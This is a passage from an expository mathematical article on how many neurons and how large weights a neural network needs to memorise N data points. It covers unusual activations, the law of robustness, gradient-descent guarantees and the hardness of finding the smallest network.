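Tight pairs of points also explain why the deep networks of Vardi and colleagues, with only about √N parameters, need a minimum distance between points. Yang and Yang cite a 2026 result by Siegel showing that if this minimum distance shrinks exponentially in N, ReLU networks again need on the order of N parameters, even for two labels.

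### Activations with unlimited capacity

The conditions on the activation in Sontag's theorem are essential. In the argument with tight pairs, the parameters might grow without limit as the pairs shrink, so that no limiting solution exists, as happens with the sine.

A single neuron that outputs sin(θx) for a number x can produce all eight sign patterns on the points 1, √2 and √3 as θ varies. For example, θ = 8 gives outputs of about 0.99, −0.95 and 0.96, so the signs alternate. More generally, suppose that no combination of N points with integer coefficients equals zero unless all the coefficients are zero. This holds for almost every set of N numbers. Some θ then brings the outputs as close as we like to any given list of N numbers between −1 and 1. One sine neuron with one adjustable weight therefore shatters almost every set of N points, however large N is.

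The sine's endless oscillation may seem to be the culprit, but a sigmoid can hide the same behaviour. Take

φ(t) = ½ + arctan(t)/π + cos(t) / (10(1 + t²)).

This function is analytic, increases everywhere, and runs from 0 to 1. On a graph, it looks much like the logistic function. But if two neurons receive opposite inputs, the arctangents cancel:

φ(θx) + φ(−θx) − 1 = cos(θx) / (5(1 + θ²x²)).

The denominator is positive, so the sign is that of cos(θx). Two neurons with one shared parameter can therefore realise every dichotomy of almost every point set. Sigmoids of this kind date back to Sontag's work in 1992. They show that a lower bound for binary labels requires more than a smooth, bounded and steadily increasing activation. The logistic function and tanh avoid the problem because they have no hidden oscillation.

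This unlimited capacity does not extend to fitting real labels exactly. The sine and the modified sigmoid are continuously differentiable, so by Sard's theorem a network using either one still needs at least N parameters for an exact fit. With fewer parameters, such a network can come as close as desired to almost any labels in the allowed range, but only for enormous values of θ.

Less extreme activations can also exceed the limit for threshold networks, which can shatter at most on the order of W log W points with W weights. Koiran and Sontag's *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* shows that networks with continuous activations can shatter sets whose size grows like W². For networks in general, a bound based only on the VC dimension therefore cannot require more than about √N weights. For a single hidden layer of ReLUs, the limit on the number of points shattered is much closer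 to that of threshold networks.

### A second hidden layer

A second hidden layer loosens all these limits on neurons, because it multiplies the pieces that the first layer creates instead of adding to them. Yun and colleagues prove that two ReLU layers of 2√N neurons each can fit any real labels between −1 and 1 on any N distinct points. For 10,000 points, that is 400 neurons in total, compared with at least 9,998 in one layer. By counting pieces, they also show that two ReLU layers need at least 141 neurons for some such data, so the order √N is right. Baum had suggested in 1988 that two layers of threshold neurons might achieve this order for suitably restricted points. The second layer saves neurons but does not lower the minimum number of parameters, since two layers of about √N neurons have about N connections between them. Under Yang and Yang's width–depth bounds, two layers need a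 width of order √N for arbitrary real labels, however far apart the points are, and at least order √(N/log N) for binary labels.

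## What small memorising networks cost: large weights, steep functions and hard training

Networks with only about N/d neurons tend to have very large weights and outputs that change steeply between data points, and training may not find these networks.

### Total weight

Bubeck and colleagues measure the size of a network's weights by its total weight,

W(f) = Σ |a_j| √(‖w_j‖² + b_j²),

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons. Doubling a ReLU's hidden weights and bias while halving its output weight changes neither the function nor the total weight, so rescaling cannot hide large weights. Work by Peter Bartlett in 1998 linked this measure more closely than the number of neurons to performance on new inputs.

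For some data sets, the total weight must be at least on the order of √N, however many neurons the network has. To show this, Bubeck and colleagues take points on the unit sphere with random labels of 1 and −1, multiply the network's output at each point by the label, and add up the results. If the network's squared error is at most half that of always outputting zero, this sum is at least N/4. A single neuron of weight 1 reaches only about √N, because its positive and negative terms nearly cancel when the labels are random. The network's sum is at most its total weight times the best single neuron's sum, so reaching N/4 requires a total weight at least on the order of √N.

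For 10,000 points, √N is 100, but the ReLU strips need far more weight. On random points with random labels of 1 and −1, Bubeck and colleagues estimate the strips' total weight as at least on the order of N²/√d, which is 10 million in 100 dimensions. Each pair of ReLUs divides by δ, and 1/δ is about N√d because the nearest other data point is typically about 1/(N√d) from a strip's hyperplane. Multiplying N√d by about N/d neurons gives N²/√d. The version with parallel hyperplanes has the same problem because its thresholds must fit into gaps of about the same size.

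### Two networks with smaller weights

Bubeck and colleagues describe two alternatives that build the network a neuron or two at a time. Each round adds neurons whose combined outputs correlate with the remaining errors, scaled so that the squared error falls by at least a fraction r. About log(1/ε)/r rounds are enough to reduce the squared error to ε times its initial value.

In the tangent-kernel network, each piece is a derivative neuron made of two nearly equal ReLUs. The main weight vector u is random, and only the small change v depends on the data. The vector v is the sum of the inputs x_i with positive u·x_i, each multiplied by the remaining error at that point. The network is named after the neural tangent kernel, which describes networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values.

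On random data, each round removes about d/N of the squared error, up to logarithmic factors, so about (N/d) log(1/ε) neurons reduce the expected squared error to ε times the sum of the squared labels. But the constants are large. For 10,000 random points in 100 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires more than 10,000 neurons, so it guarantees a saving only in much higher dimensions. The total weight is at least on the order of N√N, or a million in this example, because each pair of neurons is still divided by a small δ.

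The harmonic network avoids this division. A derivative neuron needs a small δ to suppress the higher-order terms in the activation's Taylor series. With the activation t³, for example,

[(t + δs)³ − t³] / δ = 3t²s + 3δts² + δ²s³,

which is close to the derivative term 3t²s only when δ is small. Bubeck and colleagues instead average over complex numbers. The average of (t + as)³/a over a = 1, i, −1 and −i is exactly 3t²s, however large s is.

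ReLU has no suitable extension to complex inputs, so the construction starts with polynomial neurons. It then writes each one as a mixture of ReLUs with real weights and picks from the mixture a single ReLU that correlates well with the remaining errors.

For random points on the unit sphere, the harmonic network has about N/(dε) neurons and a total weight of about √N/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Both are close to the minimum when ε is fixed. The error guarantee excludes up to about d points, because the procedure drops points whose remaining errors grow too large.

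The logarithmic factors are enormous for datasets of ordinary size. Even if no two of 10,000 points had an inner product above 0.1, the bound on the number of neurons would include a factor of (log N)⁵⁶, about 10⁵⁴, so the theorem is informative only about growth rates.

The table compares the three networks on random data, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the weights.

| Network | Neurons | Total weight | N = 10,000, d = 100 | Fit |
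|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU strips | 4⌈N/d⌉ | At least N²/√d | 10,000,000 | Exact |
| Tangent-kernel | About (N/d) log(1/ε) | At least N√N | 1,000,000 | Relative squared error ε |
| Harmonic | About N/(dε) | √N/ε | 100/ε | Squared error ε, except on up to about d points |

Limiting the weights also removes the unlimited capacity of activations such as the sine. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, consider random points with random binary labels, and bound both the length of each hidden weight vector and the root-mean-square output weight by R. If the network gives clearly more than half the points the correct sign, with outputs at least δ from zero, then N is at most on the order of md log(Rd/δ). With moderate weights and margins, even binary labels therefore require about N/d neurons, up to a logarithmic factor.

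### Why few neurons make a steep function

The Lipschitz constant measures a function's maximum steepness. Threshold networks have jumps, so their Lipschitz constant is infinite. For ReLU networks, the total weight is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, but large weights can cancel, so a network with a large total weight isn't necessarily steep.

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured in 2020 that having too few neurons forces a network that memorises data to be steep. Suppose the data are N random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with random labels of 1 and −1. The conjecture is that, for any Lipschitz activation, with high probability every network with m neurons that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(N/m). This lower bound is of order √d with N/d neurons and constant with N neurons. They proved the conjecture when N is close to d, and for polynomial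 activations of degree p when N is close to d^p.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar law for many kinds of model, up to logarithmic factors, on the assumption that the weights grow at most polynomially. The idea is to compare two quantities:

- On a high-dimensional sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant. Its values typically lie within about L/√d of their mean, so the probability that one fixed function fits N random labels is only about e^(−Nd/L²), up to a constant in the exponent.
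- A model with P parameters of moderate size can produce only about e^P noticeably different functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

For one of these functions to fit the data, P must be at least about Nd/L², so L must be at least about √(Nd/P). A network with m neurons has about md parameters, so its L must be at least about √(N/m). Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about Nd parameters, d times as many as fitting it at all. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) also settled the conjecture for networks with bounded weights.

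These laws describe growth rates better than they predict actual slopes. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the Bubeck–Sellke law with explicit constants. This version applies only to data sets of more than 11,000 points, even in the most favourable case, and its lower bound includes a factor of 1/512. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists extensions of the law to arbitrary bounded data and to common classification losses.

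The proof by counting different functions fails if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks with one more layer and huge weights that violate the law of robustness. Single-hidden-layer networks with unrestricted weights therefore needed a different proof.

### Kinks that cannot cancel

Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture up to a logarithm for continuous activations made of straight pieces, including ReLU. With high probability, every network with m neurons that fits the random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least

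c √(N / (m log(CmNd))),

where c and C are constants that depend only on the number of pieces. This holds however large the weights are, and even if the network only brings the mean squared error down to ½. The points can come from the unit sphere in three or more dimensions or, when the dimension is large enough, from a Gaussian distribution.

The proof counts functions instead of weight settings:

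1. Rewrite the network as a linear function plus ReLUs of the form α_j max(0, u_j·x − t_j), where each u_j has length 1. Merge any ReLUs that share a hyperplane, so that each remaining one has a hyperplane, or kink, of its own.
2. On the hyperplane of neuron j, choose a point that lies on no other neuron's hyperplane. Near this point, all the other neurons are linear.
3. Cross the hyperplane there at a right angle. The slope changes by exactly α_j. If the Lipschitz constant is L, the slopes before and after both lie between −L and L, so |α_j| is at most 2L. (On the sphere, the bound also depends on t_j.)
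4. The rewritten weights are therefore bounded in terms of L, whatever the original weights were. The counting argument of Bubeck and Sellke then applies.

Thin ReLU strips are steep for the reason given in the third step. In the strip that gave (0,0) and (1,2) the labels 3 and 5, neuron A has output weight −25 and a hidden weight vector of length √5. The slope therefore changes by 25√5 ≈ 56 across A's hyperplane, so it must be at least 28 on one side, and the Lipschitz constant must be at least 28 too. The slope reaches about 58, although a function with a Lipschitz constant of about 3.5 could fit the same eight points.

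On a circle, a neuron's kink is only two points, and other neurons' kinks can together cover the same two points. Shmalo gives four ReLUs whose kinks cancel this way, which is why the theorem for the sphere starts at three dimensions.

With more neurons, a network can fit the data with a less steep function. Shmalo describes a network of 2N ReLUs with a Lipschitz constant below 5, for unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/8 in absolute value. For each data point x_i, the network adds y_i times a ramp that rises from 0 where x_i·x = 0.75 to 1 at x_i itself. Each ramp is non-zero only on a cap of the sphere around its point. The condition on the inner products keeps the caps from overlapping, so the slopes of different ramps never add up.

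The second ReLU in each ramp switches on only where x_i·x is greater than 1. This never happens on the unit sphere, so N ReLUs are enough there. With labels of 1 and −1, their total weight is 5N, or 50,000 for 10,000 points. This is far above the order of √N, but the function is still not steep. Random points satisfy the condition once d is at least some multiple of log N, which is roughly 2,000 dimensions for 10,000 points.

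It is not yet known whether a network with m neurons, where m is between N/d and N, can achieve the √(N/m) lower bound on steepness. Shmalo trained ReLU networks of three widths on 192 random points in 24 dimensions, penalising large weights to encourage less steep functions.

| Neurons | Measured Lipschitz constant | √(N/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

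The measured values are consistent with the lower bound, but they hardly fall as the width increases sixteenfold. Training may have failed to find less steep networks, so the experiment does not settle whether the rate is achievable. It is also unknown whether the logarithm in Shmalo's theorem is necessary.

### Smooth activations

The kink argument fails for smooth activations, because two nearly equal smooth neurons can have large output weights of opposite sign and still add up to a function with a small slope. The tanh network that gave (1,0) and (0,1) the labels 3 and 5 has output weights of 100 and −99 and a total weight of about 290, but its slope inside the unit circle is at most about 14.

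Shmalo proves the conjecture for a single neuron with any Lipschitz activation, without a logarithm, if N is large enough compared with d. The conjecture also holds for two or three neurons under further conditions on N and d. It remains open for smooth activations with unrestricted weights at larger widths, including about N/d neurons. It is therefore unknown whether the small smooth networks of Madden and Thrampoulidis have to be steep.

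### Training with close to N/d neurons

Early proofs that gradient descent can memorise data required very wide networks. Montanari and Zhong trace the progress from a 2018 proof that needed on the order of N⁶ neurons for N data points to a later one that needs md, the number of neurons times the input dimension, to be at least on the order of N². For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, the later proof still requires about a million neurons.

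For random data, much smaller networks are enough. *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (Daniely, 2019) studies stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few data points at each step, on random points from the unit sphere with random labels of 1 and −1. With about N/d neurons, up to logarithmic factors, the trained network gives the correct sign for a fraction 1 − ε of the points. The result covers ReLU and most other common activations.

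This takes about N/ε² steps, again up to logarithmic factors. To get every point right, ε must be below 1/N, so the number of steps grows like N³. For 10,000 points, that is about 10¹² steps.

The starting weights are also unusual. The neurons start in mirrored pairs whose outputs cancel, as in *When Expressivity Meets Trainability*. The output weights are large, so tiny changes to the hidden weights can fit the labels. Over such small changes, the network's output depends almost linearly on its hidden weights, so training behaves like a much simpler linear problem. Daniely left open whether the result holds for the standard random start.

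*Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks* (Daniely, 2020) shows that a single gradient step can also be enough to memorise Gaussian points with random binary labels. The step adds a contribution from each data point to each neuron's weights. A point's own contribution pushes its output towards the correct sign by an amount of order log d, while everything else adds noise of order √(log d). For large d, the push exceeds the noise at every point, so every output has the correct sign.

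The theorem allows N up to md/log⁴d. It requires m to be at least log⁴d, and the initial hidden weight vectors must be perpendicular, so m can be at most d. In 100 dimensions log⁴d is about 450, so no network can meet both conditions. That becomes possible at about 5,500 dimensions. The activation must also have an average slope of zero on Gaussian inputs, as the absolute value does but ReLU does not.

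Both of Daniely's results concern signs. Montanari and Zhong fit arbitrary real labels on random points, using the linear model

f(x) = Σ (v_j·x) φ′(w_j·x),

in which the w_j are random and only the vectors v_j change. Fitting the labels means solving N linear equations in md unknowns. With high probability a solution exists for every labelling if N is at most md/(log md)^C for some constant C, provided N and d are large and N grows no faster than a fixed power of d. A network with 2m neurons can approximate this model as closely as desired.

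For smooth activations, Montanari and Zhong also show that training an actual network of 2m neurons reaches zero error under nearly the same condition. They fix the output weights at ±α/√m and train by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The error shrinks exponentially if α is at least on the order of N/√(md). With about N/d neurons, this condition requires α to be at least on the order of √N. With the standard choice of α, about 1, md would have to be at least on the order of N², as in earlier work.

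Large weights take the place of extra neurons. If we rescale the inputs to length 1, the network's total weight is at least on the order of N, compared with a minimum on the order of √N. Montanari and Zhong suspect that the requirement for extra width at α ≈ 1 comes from the proof and that a better analysis could weaken it.

In experiments with ReLU in 20 dimensions, the training error of the linear model dropped sharply to zero as md passed N. The error on new inputs was largest near the same threshold, where the model was just large enough to memorise the data, and fell as the number of neurons increased further.

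None of these guarantees covers every set of points in general position. In the experiments in *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019), a single-hidden-layer network trained by gradient descent memorised the MNIST digits, but only after the researchers added a little Gaussian noise to make the images meet the theorem's conditions.

### Finding the smallest network for one labelling

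A particular labelling may need far fewer neurons than the worst case, but finding the smallest network that fits it is computationally hard. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold neurons and a threshold output can separate two given classes of points.

Their proof encodes a standard NP-complete problem, that of deciding whether the elements of a collection of sets can be coloured with two colours so that no set is all one colour. Each element gets its own coordinate. For each element, there is a negative point with a 1 in that element's coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The positive points are the origin and, for each set, the point with ones at the set's elements and zeros elsewhere.

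Suppose two half-spaces both contain every positive point, and every negative point lies outside at least one of them. Colour each element according to a half-space that excludes its point. If all the elements of a set had the same colour, one half-space w·x + b ≥ 0 would exclude all their points, so w·x + b would be negative at each of them but at least 0 at the origin. It would then also be negative at the set's own point, which is impossible because that point is a positive point and the half-space contains it. The colouring therefore solves the puzzle, and any solution to the puzzle gives two such half-spaces. Blum and Rivest add a few more points to force the output neuron to combine the two hidden neurons in this way.

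Baum's construction takes only polynomial time because it does not look for the smallest network.

For points on a line, the smallest threshold network that fits a binary labelling is easy to find, because it has as many neurons as there are label changes. Vincent Froese and Christoph Hertrich proved in 2023 that the problem is already NP-hard in the plane, for both threshold and ReLU networks.
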